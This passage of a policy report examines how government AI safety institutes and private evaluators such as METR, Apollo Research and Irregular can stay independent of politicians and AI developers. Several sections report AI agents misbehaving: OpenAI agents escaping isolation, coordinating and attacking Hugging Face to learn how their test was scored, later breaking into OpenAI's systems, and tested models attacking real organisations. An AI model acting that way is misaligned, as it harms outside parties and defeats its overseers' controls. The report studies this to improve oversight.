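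Ministers could attach money to each new duty. At Denmark's environmental agency, policymakers must assess whether they can realistically enforce a new rule before they adopt it, and Knill and colleagues credit such coordination with keeping resources matched to duties. They are more doubtful about "one in, one out" schemes, in which governments promise to abolish a rule for each one they add. Eighteen democracies have tried such schemes, usually without an outside body to enforce them, and American agencies have evaded theirs by combining several provisions into one rule. A minister could similarly describe three new tasks as one. An order to an AI institute should therefore state how many person-weeks it will take and who will pay for them.

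Higher pay would help with recruitment. The technical posts in NIST's request pay $143,913 or $169,279, which is 13 to 26 per cent less than the $195,200 salary IFP uses in its estimates. IFP thinks the centre needs to offer at least the top ordinary federal grade. Senior researchers would need more, which special federal hiring rules allow. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) also calls for well-paid, nonpartisan technical staff. Even so, no government is likely to match what AI companies pay, as the EU AI Office's long vacancies suggest.

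Short tours of duty attract people who wouldn't take a permanent government job, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* already offers guest research posts alongside ordinary federal hiring. But frequent turnover means more time spent on training. If the invented institute's thirty testers all served two years, fifteen would be new each year. With ten weeks of training each, the institute would lose 150 person-weeks a year, almost as much as its original shortage. Tours also increase the worry that testers will go easy on a future employer. A permanent core with a smaller number of visitors would limit both problems.

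Institutes could share work. CAISI and UK AISI have an agreement to share research and model testing, according to Transformer. If a partner took over five of the 25 evaluations in the example, the institute would go from a shortage of 180 person-weeks to a surplus of 120. Other agencies can also help, and IFP expects CAISI to develop tests for weapons risks with the energy and homeland security departments. However, a government can quickly interrupt sharing. In September 2026, Washington asked companies to withhold new models from UK AISI. Some duplication is worth keeping, because a second tester may catch dangers that the first missed or preferred not to report.

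A phased mandate may be the most practical remedy for a body with CAISI's budget. The government would assign the institute a few risks at first and add others only when it had the staff to handle them. IFP's "limited" centre could serve as the first phase. IFP also expects testers to spend more time building tests at first and then move to running them, which would free some people for later duties. But a subject postponed for lack of staff may never be taken up again, or a minister may use staffing as an excuse to avoid an unwelcome one. Setting dates for each phase and publishing the reasons for any delay would make both less likely.

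### Can an institute refuse urgent work?

All these remedies require an institute to say no sometimes, and a serious objection is that doing so could weaken it. Politicians remember who helped them in a crisis. If a director replies that the testers are busy until March, the president may ask somebody else, and the institute may lose both influence and its best argument for a larger budget. UK AISI gained a lot of its standing from fast work, such as its early findings on Mythos.

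CAISI's recent history seems to support the objection only in part. When the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of cyber vulnerabilities, in July 2026, NDTV noted that CAISI was not among the participants. But there is no evidence that CAISI had refused to help, and being available had given it little say over Anthropic's models a month earlier.

Rushed work is also risky. If an institute tells ministers a model is safe enough after a week of superficial testing, and someone then uses the model to help attack a hospital, the institute will lose more influence than it would have by asking for another week.

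An institute can avoid most outright refusals by keeping some time free. In the example, it could promise 18 full evaluations a year instead of 22 and reserve the remaining 240 person-weeks for urgent requests. In a quiet year, it would use the reserve for four more evaluations. Budget officials might see the reserve as waste and try to cut it, so the institute would need to publish how it used the time.

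If a request exceeded the reserve, the director could reply within a day, naming the evaluations it would displace. The minister could still insist, but then an elected politician would have decided which tests to drop, and the decision would be on record.

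## Are private evaluators better protected?

Officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments, but they could not give that order to a private evaluator. METR, an American non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, less than three weeks after the Wall Street Journal reported the halt.

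Politicians can still put indirect pressure on a private evaluator such as METR. UK AISI is one of its donors, and the EU AI Office pays it for technical advice. The US government could also ask companies to withhold a model from METR, as it did with UK AISI in September. But AI companies are the greater danger to private evaluators, because they can refuse them access and they pay many of them.

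### METR: donations and free computing

METR's funding comes mainly from donations by foundations and individuals. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. The rule on employees used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, a forum thread, METR's founder wrote that it was open to gifts from such employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding.

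METR accepts free use of AI companies' models, and calls this free use significant. In its conflict-of-interest statement, it promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports.

METR's access has improved. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described its early tests as informal pilots and said it had no formal access commitments from any company. By May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were letting METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. According to METR, none of the companies had editorial control over the resulting report, but each could decide which of its confidential evidence METR made public. A company could therefore withhold the evidence that would convince readers of a conclusion.

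### Six days inside OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate from its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

- OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators had seven questions to answer about what the agents did and why.
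- The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry, its planned fixes, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's systems.
- METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information. METR could describe the general terms of the work, and a statement at the top of its report would show whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation.

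OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. The investigators started with about 285 records of individual agents, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied more records, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators estimate that these cover just over 90 per cent of the relevant activity on the agents' main message board.

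This was enough to establish that roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an automated program scored their test.

METR acknowledged weaknesses in its work. Its investigators couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They couldn't read all the records in the time they had, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often accepted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and METR could not rule out that the agents had lied.

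A footnote in the report gives rare direct evidence of how dependence on access can affect an evaluator. METR said it relies on strong working relationships with companies and worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and a captured evaluator would probably not have published the footnote. But although METR took no fee, it still weighed future access against candour, much like the institute in the earlier access example.

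Some readers blamed OpenAI. One comment on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms and called for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has, by law if necessary. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself had asked for more access in July, wanting outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The investigators at OpenAI could not run the main model, and their scope did not include how it came to behave as it did.

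### Apollo Research: fees and a product to sell

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. Unlike METR, it generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a market price. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) gives its rules on conflicts of interest:

- It refuses payment that depends on the outcome of its work.
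- It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

Apollo argues that evaluators should charge because they deserve fair pay, as in more established industries. Fees could also help with overload. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's ability to hire, particularly given what AI companies were paying their staff.

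However, the published rules forbid investments from the developers being evaluated but do not mention product sales to them. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It had raised money from investors and was setting up a separate team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents. It said it would first offer these tools to companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents, which could include the developers it evaluates. An evaluator hoping to sell a company a large monitoring contract has a reason to avoid upsetting it, even if the evaluation fee is fixed.

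Apollo has tried to protect its purpose by reserving board seats for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so the other two directors could outvote him.

Apollo's norms also leave its freedom to publish unclear. Every new project starts at the highest level of secrecy, and staff must justify sharing more. This is sensible for dangerous research, but the norms do not cover whether a client can block an unwelcome finding. Refusing to misrepresent results would keep Apollo from endorsing a misleading summary, but a client might still be able to insist that it publish nothing.

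### Irregular's public mistake

Irregular, a start-up based in Tel Aviv, tests whether AI models can carry out cyber-attacks. Holmes, in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired it. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Irregular has raised $80 million in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* says the start-up already earns millions in revenue.

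In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during tests that Irregular ran. The models were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a connection was open. Irregular had also invented a company for the models to attack, and did not notice that its name matched a real website.

The mistake went unnoticed for months. In response to OpenAI's incident, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs in July and found three incidents, the earliest from April, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. That suggests Anthropic, as the client, shared some responsibility, since either company could have checked the connection before testing began.

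Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that evaluations typically involve thousands of simulations and take 48 to 72 hours. The firm says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. The paper doesn't list the deadline as a cause, but such a schedule leaves little time to find a rare fault. The incidents look more like a case of Stinchcombe's liability of newness than of capture, because a young firm was doing difficult work for demanding clients before it had reliable routines.

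Irregular's disclosure is more relevant to capture. Irregular waited until its customers had commented publicly, which it described as respecting their processes, so their timetables affected when the public heard its account. The account gave no total for the incidents. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The Record contrasted Irregular's post with UK AISI's report on its own testing incident, which named the models, counted the incidents and promised an independent review.

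One of The Record's criticisms, that Irregular didn't state whether it had told the victims, seems unfair, because the post on Irregular's website says the firm ensured they were notified. Irregular also promised closer monitoring and a paper on safer testing. It has since cut off internet access for every model it tests, according to a person who spoke to Semafor.

| | METR | Apollo Research | Irregular |
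|---|---|---|---|
| Main income | Donations, plus a small EU contract | Fees, investors and some philanthropy | Fees and investors |
| What companies control | Access, and the release of their confidential information | Access and fees | Access and fees |
| Publication | Publishes reports after companies review confidential material | Decides project by project, starting from secrecy | Published its account of the incidents after its clients had |
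| Stated rules on conflicts | No company money or donations from frontier developers' staff; disclosure of remaining conflicts | No outcome-based pay, and no grants or investments from clients | None in its account of the incidents |

### Demand from companies and lawmakers

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. These "embedded" evaluators could see far more than visitors can. Apollo Research argues that meaningful external testing requires the same access that employees have. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for a year may adopt their outlook, and the company can still end the arrangement despite its pledge.

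The White House's voluntary AI accord, whose signers are to hire auditors, also leaves the companies a good deal of control.

An Illinois law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance from 1 January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). They must also publish summaries. Although the audits are compulsory, the developers still commission them. AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing and is led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, endorsed the bill.

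California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer sued over harm caused by a certified model could have used the certificate as a defence. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from a body that lost its independence from the industry. But the legal protection from a certificate would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

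In its 2025 form, AB 1405 would have required anyone carrying out an AI audit under state law to enrol with a state agency, which would publish the auditor's details and accept complaints. Enrolment would have made bad auditors easier to identify, but it is a weaker check than a licence that requires passing an exam.

There are probably too few qualified people to meet all this demand. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking only part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and three investigators needed six days to answer seven questions about one incident at OpenAI. There are also few specialised firms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all used Irregular, and ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular also lists Google as a customer. If new laws arrive before enough auditors are trained, developers may get audits that meet the legal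 requirement but find very little.

### When the client pays the auditor

The credit-rating agencies that banks paid before the 2008 crisis are a warning about auditors who depend on their clients. So is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after misleading investors about its finances. By offending Enron, Andersen could have lost the fees for other services as well as the audit fee. Apollo could face a similar conflict if it sold monitoring tools to a developer it evaluates.

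A simple calculation shows when reputation can keep such an auditor honest. Suppose it has *k* clients, all equally valuable. If it writes an adverse report, it loses that client with probability *q*. If it writes a lenient report instead, there is a probability *r* that someone exposes it, and it then loses all its clients. Honesty is the better business decision if

*r·k ≥ q*

Suppose an adverse report has a 30 per cent chance of losing the auditor its client. An auditor with 30 clients will be honest if it sees at least a 1 per cent chance of exposure. With four clients, that chance has to be at least 7.5 per cent. There are few frontier developers, so their auditors are likely to have few clients. Confidentiality makes the problem worse by reducing the chance of exposure.

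The calculation also assumes that clients leave an auditor once they learn it is lenient. Investors often want accurate accounts because they could lose money, and they can pressure a company that hires a discredited auditor. But much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people who neither own shares in the developer nor choose its auditor. If developers mainly want a certificate, an auditor exposed as lenient could even gain clients.

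### Does competition between evaluators help?

Competition has advantages. A second evaluator may find what the first missed, and a company unhappy with slow or careless work can go elsewhere. Developers also benefit from a report that outsiders believe. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could have hired a friendlier investigator, but it invited METR, whose conclusions are more persuasive because it refuses company money. Paying Irregular did not stop its clients from naming it publicly when its tests went wrong. R Street could reasonably cite both cases in support of private oversight.

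The developers in these examples were under intense public scrutiny. A routine compliance audit is different, because few outsiders will read it closely and the company may only want to pass. The evidence from credit ratings is discouraging. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

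Competition is therefore most likely to protect quality when the people who rely on an evaluation can judge it and have some say in who does it. AI audits seldom meet either condition today.

### Separating the auditor from the client

The best evidence for a remedy comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment in which they assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted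 less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve by itself. Rechecking would also be harder with AI, because a second evaluation of a frontier model may take weeks and needs the developer's cooperation, while a second inspector can measure the same chimney in an afternoon.

In 2010, after the financial crisis, the US Senate approved an amendment under which a board would have assigned rating agencies to certain new securities. The final law replaced the amendment with a requirement to study the idea first, and regulators never adopted the assignment system. A similar system for AI would need more than a handful of qualified evaluators, because otherwise a developer could often guess which one it would get.

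Developers could instead pay fees into a common fund, in proportion to their revenue, and an independent board could spend the money on evaluations. A developer could then no longer punish an evaluator by withholding its fee, although it could still delay access. The board would have to set the fees in advance so that companies couldn't threaten to cut the total after a year of unfavorable reports.

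Minimum standards could address some of the problems at METR, Apollo and Irregular. They might require evaluators to disclose all income and free services from a developer, sell no other products to companies they audit, and publish any limits a client placed on their work. METR already does much of this voluntarily. Standards should also cover safe testing, as Irregular's mistake shows. Tests can also be hidden from the client. Google DeepMind researchers said of one pilot that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to MINT Research.

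Someone has to enforce such standards. After Enron, Congress passed a law that barred auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit. The law also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers and inspects the firms that audit public companies. Some proposals would give CAISI a similar role by having it license AI auditors.

Public oversight of this kind would make private evaluators less dependent on their clients but expose them to more political pressure. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the accounting board's members and can dismiss them. It removed the board's chairman in June 2021, less than five months after a new president took office. A licensing body whose director was equally exposed to political pressure could threaten to revoke an AI evaluator's licence, a much stronger threat than any politician can make against METR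 today.

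## Which laws and budget rules could protect an institute from political interference?

CAISI has no founding statute, so the administration can change its name, leadership and duties without asking Congress. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would do little to prevent a repeat of that year's events, when the White House reportedly pushed out a director and officials told the centre to stop publishing.

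### The two proposals in Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte and others tried to establish the centre in statute through a 2024 spending bill, according to Brookings. At a hearing in January 2026, he argued that it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to start a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supported a statute at the same hearing but wanted the centre to concentrate on technical standards.

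The committee approved Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) contains the 22 June text. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had also written a much longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

| | H.R. 9363, text of 22 June | Great American AI Act, June draft |
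|---|---|---|
| Location | Inside NIST | In the Commerce Department, with no requirement to stay in NIST |
| Director | The commerce secretary appoints, through the head of NIST | The commerce secretary appoints |
| Fixed term or limits on removal | None | None |
| Money authorised | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029, plus fees |
| Publication of the centre's own tests | Optional | No rule |
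| Yearly report to Congress | From the secretary | From the director |
| Power over companies | None | Licenses the auditors that developers must use |
| Expiry | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment |

Neither text has a clause on the centre's independence. The closest provision is a paragraph in H.R. 9363 headed "Integrity", which requires the director to follow NIST's internal review procedures for publications, but only "as determined practicable and appropriate by the Director".

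The bill's provision for moving the centre is also limited. Under the June text, the secretary "may" study taking CAISI out of NIST if he thinks it appropriate, and the study would cover only other places within the Commerce Department. Transformer's report that the bill calls for a study makes the provision sound stronger than it is.

The $20 million is an authorisation, which permits Congress to spend up to that amount but provides no money. Congress could pass the bill and still give the centre only $10 million. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House rule that prevents bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

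The committee voted 29 to 0 for an amended version, according to the bill tracker Modern Action, so the final wording may differ from the June text. The longer draft had more trouble because most Democrats thought one part, which would override state laws on how companies build AI models, was too broad. Its sponsors split it into separate bills and put the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July.

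*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and said the pieces that had cleared committee could come to a vote together in December. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters of any bill that has not become law by then will have to start again.

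### A founding statute

A statute fixes an agency's existence and duties until Congress changes them, which helps to explain why Lewis found statutory agencies harder to close.

Both proposals weaken this protection by expiring. An ordinary statute stays in force until Congress changes it. Under these proposals, Congress would have to pass another bill to keep the protection, and a few determined opponents can often delay a bill. If Congress had enacted the Great American AI Act at the end of 2026, the centre's legal basis would lapse at the end of 2029, in the first year of the next presidential term. H.R. 9363 would last until the end of 2031. Either expiry date is hard to reconcile with Obernolte's argument for continuity.

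Expiry dates serve a democratic purpose because they make Congress review the law. Nobody knows what AI testing will require in five years, and a permanent statute could leave the centre with obsolete duties. A safer law would schedule the review but keep the centre open until Congress voted to close it.

A statute might have prevented the centre's two changes of name, although President Trump got around a similar restriction in September 2025 by ordering officials to use "Department of War" as a secondary title for the Department of Defense, whose legal name only Congress can change. The change of mission in June 2025 would have been harder to prevent, because H.R. 9363 lists so many duties that a secretary could emphasise foreign competition one year and biological weapons the next without breaking the law.

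### A director who is hard to remove

A director with a secure job can refuse an improper order. Legislators usually try to provide that security by setting a fixed term and allowing the government to dismiss the director only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The drawback is that a newly elected president may have to work for years with someone who opposes his policies.

Congress used this design for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which it created in 2010 to protect customers of banks and lenders. The director had a five-year term, and the president could dismiss him only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down that limit by five votes to four, objecting that the law gave substantial power to one person whom the president could not control. President Biden was the first to benefit from the ruling, when Trump's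 appointee resigned at his request on Biden's first day in office. In February 2025, Trump dismissed Biden's appointee, Rohit Chopra, about twenty months before his term ended.

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. It overruled the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect them. This largely rules out protecting an agency through a board of several members, which had still seemed possible after *Seila Law*.

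The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who exercise it for him. On the same day, the Court upheld protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of its distinct history. An AI testing centre founded in 2023 would be very unlikely to qualify for the same exception.

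CAISI's director might still have a better claim to protection from removal than a trade commissioner. The Court emphasised that the commission can issue binding regulations, decide cases and sue companies, whereas H.R. 9363 expressly denies the centre any regulatory or enforcement authority. The director would probably count as an "inferior officer", an official who works under a superior such as a department head. The Court did not decide whether Congress may still limit the removal of inferior officers, which it had allowed in two earlier cases.

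That claim could easily fail. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that she was struck by the breadth of the ruling, which could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees. The claim would be even weaker under the Great American AI Act, because licensing and disciplining auditors looks much more like executive power than testing does. An institute may therefore have to choose between stronger powers and better protection for its director.

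Job protection probably would not have saved Collin Burns in April 2026 either. The Commerce Department says he was still being onboarded, and limits on removal protect only people whose appointments are complete. A fixed term could not have kept Chris Fall from resigning in July. H.R. 9363 requires the secretary to appoint a director within three months of enactment but sets no deadline for filling later vacancies, so it would not prevent another long gap like the one after Fall's resignation.

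The Congressional Research Service describes several methods that Congress can still use. Congress could require the Senate to confirm the director, which would let senators ask a nominee about publication and make a director harder to replace. But confirmation takes time and might have left the post empty for longer.

Congress could also create a board that needs a minimum number of members, or votes from both parties, to act. This could backfire at an institute whose main job is to report, because a president could block its reports by removing board members. In January 2025 Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which left it with too few members to decide cases for most of that year.

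A milder rule would let the president dismiss the director but require him to give Congress his reasons in advance. Such a rule already covers inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside departments. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without the required 30 days' notice. That September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate the eight who had sued. A notice rule can lead a president to explain a dismissal publicly, but it gives the official little help if he ignores it.

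### Money outside the yearly budget

Congress also tried to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding. The Bureau's director requests what it needs from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap, so hostile legislators cannot cut off its funding in the yearly budget. Lenders challenged the arrangement, but the Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in 2024.

Less than a year later the arrangement was working against the Bureau. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, told staff to stop nearly all their work. He told the Federal Reserve that the Bureau needed no money for the next quarter because it had enough in reserve. He later tried to dismiss roughly 1,500 of its 1,700 employees, but lawsuits delayed the dismissals. In July Congress cut the cap on the Bureau's funding by almost half. In November government lawyers argued that the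 Federal Reserve had no earnings that the Bureau could lawfully draw on. A judge rejected that argument in December, and Vought requested $145 million the following month.

The Bureau's funding rule protected it from legislators who wanted to give it less money, but not from a director who did not want the money. Once the Court let presidents dismiss the director at will, the White House effectively controlled the Bureau's income, and Congress could not use the yearly budget to object.

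The fees in the Great American AI Act have the same weakness. The centre could collect them from licensed auditors and from developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The money would be "available to the Director, without further appropriation and without fiscal year limitation", which is strong protection from Congress. But the director "may" set fees and does not have to, so a director who wanted a smaller centre could collect nothing.

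A budget covering several years offers more modest protection by letting an institute offer longer contracts and making it harder for a minister to punish it for one report by quickly cutting its funding. The Great American AI Act would let the centre keep unspent appropriations until it used them, though Congress would still have to approve the money first. A president might also withhold money that Congress has approved. In August 2025 Trump refused to spend about $4 billion in foreign aid, and the Supreme Court let him withhold it while the case continued.

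The longer an institute's funding is protected, the less accountable it becomes. Yearly budgets let legislators ask every year what an institute has achieved, and one that wastes money should expect to lose some. Secure funding would have made little difference to CAISI in 2026, since none of that year's disputed events was a budget cut.

### A duty to publish

The halt to publication in June 2026 is the event that a statute could have made most difficult, but H.R. 9363 would not have done so. Under the bill's heading "Optional publication", the director "may make any evaluation or assessment" from the centre's main testing work public, "as the Director determines appropriate".

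This would help a little, because it names the director as the person who decides. A determined director could have told Sean Cairncross, who reportedly helped order the halt but does not run the Commerce Department, that Congress had left the decision to her. But the commerce secretary could then have dismissed her.

If the law said "shall" instead of "may", an order for complete silence would require the centre to break the law. But if the security exception let officials withhold anything they considered sensitive, they could use it to continue the halt. A narrower exception would cover only details that could help an attacker, such as the steps by which a model broke into a computer system. The centre would still have to publish the model's name, the dates and depth of the test, and a general conclusion. The official who withheld the rest would have to sign a statement of reasons and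 review it after a set period.

The law would also have to distinguish information supplied by companies from the testers' own results. Both proposals forbid the centre to publish information that a company has supplied unless the company consents. A developer might claim that the ban covers much of a test report, since the testers reached the model through the developer's systems. The confidentiality clause could then prevent the centre from publishing results that it has a duty to publish.

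Courts can enforce a reporting duty, but slowly. A 1990 law requires the US government to produce an assessment of climate change at least every four years. The Bush administration missed the November 2004 deadline, environmental groups sued, and in August 2007 a federal judge ordered the administration to finish the assessment. It appeared in May 2008, three and a half years late. A similar delay would make a report on an AI model useless to anyone deciding whether to use the model. The threat of a lawsuit might still deter some officials from missing a deadline.

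A duty to report could also change which tests the centre runs. An administration that expected an embarrassing result could tell the centre to leave a test unfinished or to spend the year testing Chinese models. Companies that rely on voluntary agreements might offer less access if they knew a report would follow. The duty should therefore cover tests that the centre starts and then abandons, and require an explanation for each.

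### What Britain did for its budget forecasts

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has the kind of legal duty that CAISI lacks. George Osborne set it up as chancellor in 2010 because people suspected that chancellors adjusted economic forecasts to suit their plans. A 2011 act requires the OBR to forecast the economy and public finances at least twice a year, publish its reports and lay them before Parliament. The act also gives it a right to the government information it needs and "complete discretion" in how it performs these duties, provided that it is objective, transparent and impartial.

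The chancellor chooses the three leading members of the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, but the House of Commons Treasury Committee must approve each appointment and consent to any dismissal. A chancellor who disliked a forecast would therefore have to persuade MPs, including members of other parties, that there was a proper reason to dismiss the member responsible.

In September 2022 a gap in the law allowed the new chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, to announce large tax cuts without requesting a forecast from the OBR, which had prepared a draft and offered to update it. Investors sold British government bonds, mainly because they were worried about the borrowing, though the missing forecast added to their doubts. The prime minister, Liz Truss, dismissed Kwarteng three weeks later. A 2024 act now requires the OBR to produce its own assessment if ministers announce very large measures without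 requesting one.

Parliament could give UK AISI similar protection. An act could require the institute to report on the models it tests and to disclose when a company or minister had prevented a test, and could give a Commons committee a veto over the appointment and dismissal of the institute's director. No British court could strike down such an act for limiting the prime minister's power. In the United States, the Senate can have a say in appointments, but the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot reserve a role for itself in dismissing officials who carry out the laws, except by impeachment.

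An AI institute would still lack one of the OBR's advantages. Lenders to the British government want honest forecasts and can punish a chancellor within hours. Few people have such an immediate financial interest in honest AI tests, so a minister who ignored the duty would probably face milder consequences.

### Reports to the legislature

A legislature can object to interference only if it knows about it. Both American proposals would require a yearly report to the House and Senate committees responsible for science and commerce, covering the centre's budget, goals, staff shortages and view of emerging dangers. Neither would require the report to list completed tests, unpublished reports or instructions from the White House.

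The report would come too late to help in an emergency. It would be due within 90 days of the president's budget proposal, which normally arrives early in the year, so Congress might not have learnt of the June 2026 halt from it until the spring of 2027. Members learnt of the halt sooner from journalists. Under H.R. 9363 the secretary would also write the report, so the department could leave out its own part in a dispute.

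A more useful rule would require the director to notify both parties' leaders on those committees within days if anyone outside the centre ordered her to withhold or change a finding. Sensitive details could go in a secret annex. Such a rule might have discouraged the halt or forced officials to explain it. The rule itself would not have reversed the halt, because members of the president's party might have decided to do nothing.

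Legislators can also interfere. Congress cut AHCPR's budget after surgeons complained about its work, and a committee could press CAISI for a harsh report on a company its members disliked. The institute should therefore have to inform the legislature about its work but not need the legislature's approval for its conclusions.

Both proposals also give the director formal access to the White House. The director "shall be included in any interagency process" on AI policy that the president's office convenes, and may send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. This could have helped Fall when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. But a right to attend meetings is of little use when the important conversations happen elsewhere, as they seem to have then.

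### Moving the centre

The Commerce Department promotes American business, so its leaders have an ongoing reason to dislike bad news about American products. Two sources told Transformer that some members of the House science committee had discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, State or War. The Energy Department already has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

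Moving the institute out of the Commerce Department would reduce the everyday pressure to help industry, but the White House could have intervened at any department, as it reportedly did at Commerce in 2026. A defence or intelligence agency would probably publish less than NIST, which has long released technical measurements.

Moving the centre out of NIST but keeping it in the Commerce Department, as the Great American AI Act would allow, might make it more exposed to political interference, because the move could remove a layer of scientific managers between the testers and the secretary. The move makes more sense if the centre will license auditors, a job that fits poorly in a standards laboratory. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary by BillTrack50. The secretary would then have a stronger interest in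 the testers' conclusions, since their report could support an emergency order or make one look unjustified.

A separate agency like the NTSB would not be subject to the department's commercial mission. But it would need its own lawyers, recruiters and security staff, which would be hard to afford on a budget of $20 million. After *Slaughter*, the president might also be able to dismiss its leaders at will.

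Congress could instead place testers in the legislative branch, beside the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending and whose head serves a 15-year term. An office there would have a weaker claim to classified intelligence, and Congress could close it, as it closed the Office of Technology Assessment. It might not be safe from the president either. In May 2025 Trump dismissed Shira Perlmutter, who ran the Copyright Office inside the Library of Congress, a day after it released a report questioning some AI companies' use of copyrighted works, though the timing does not prove that the report was the reason. An appeals court let her return to work that September while her lawsuit continued.

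### Should elected governments be able to overrule testers?

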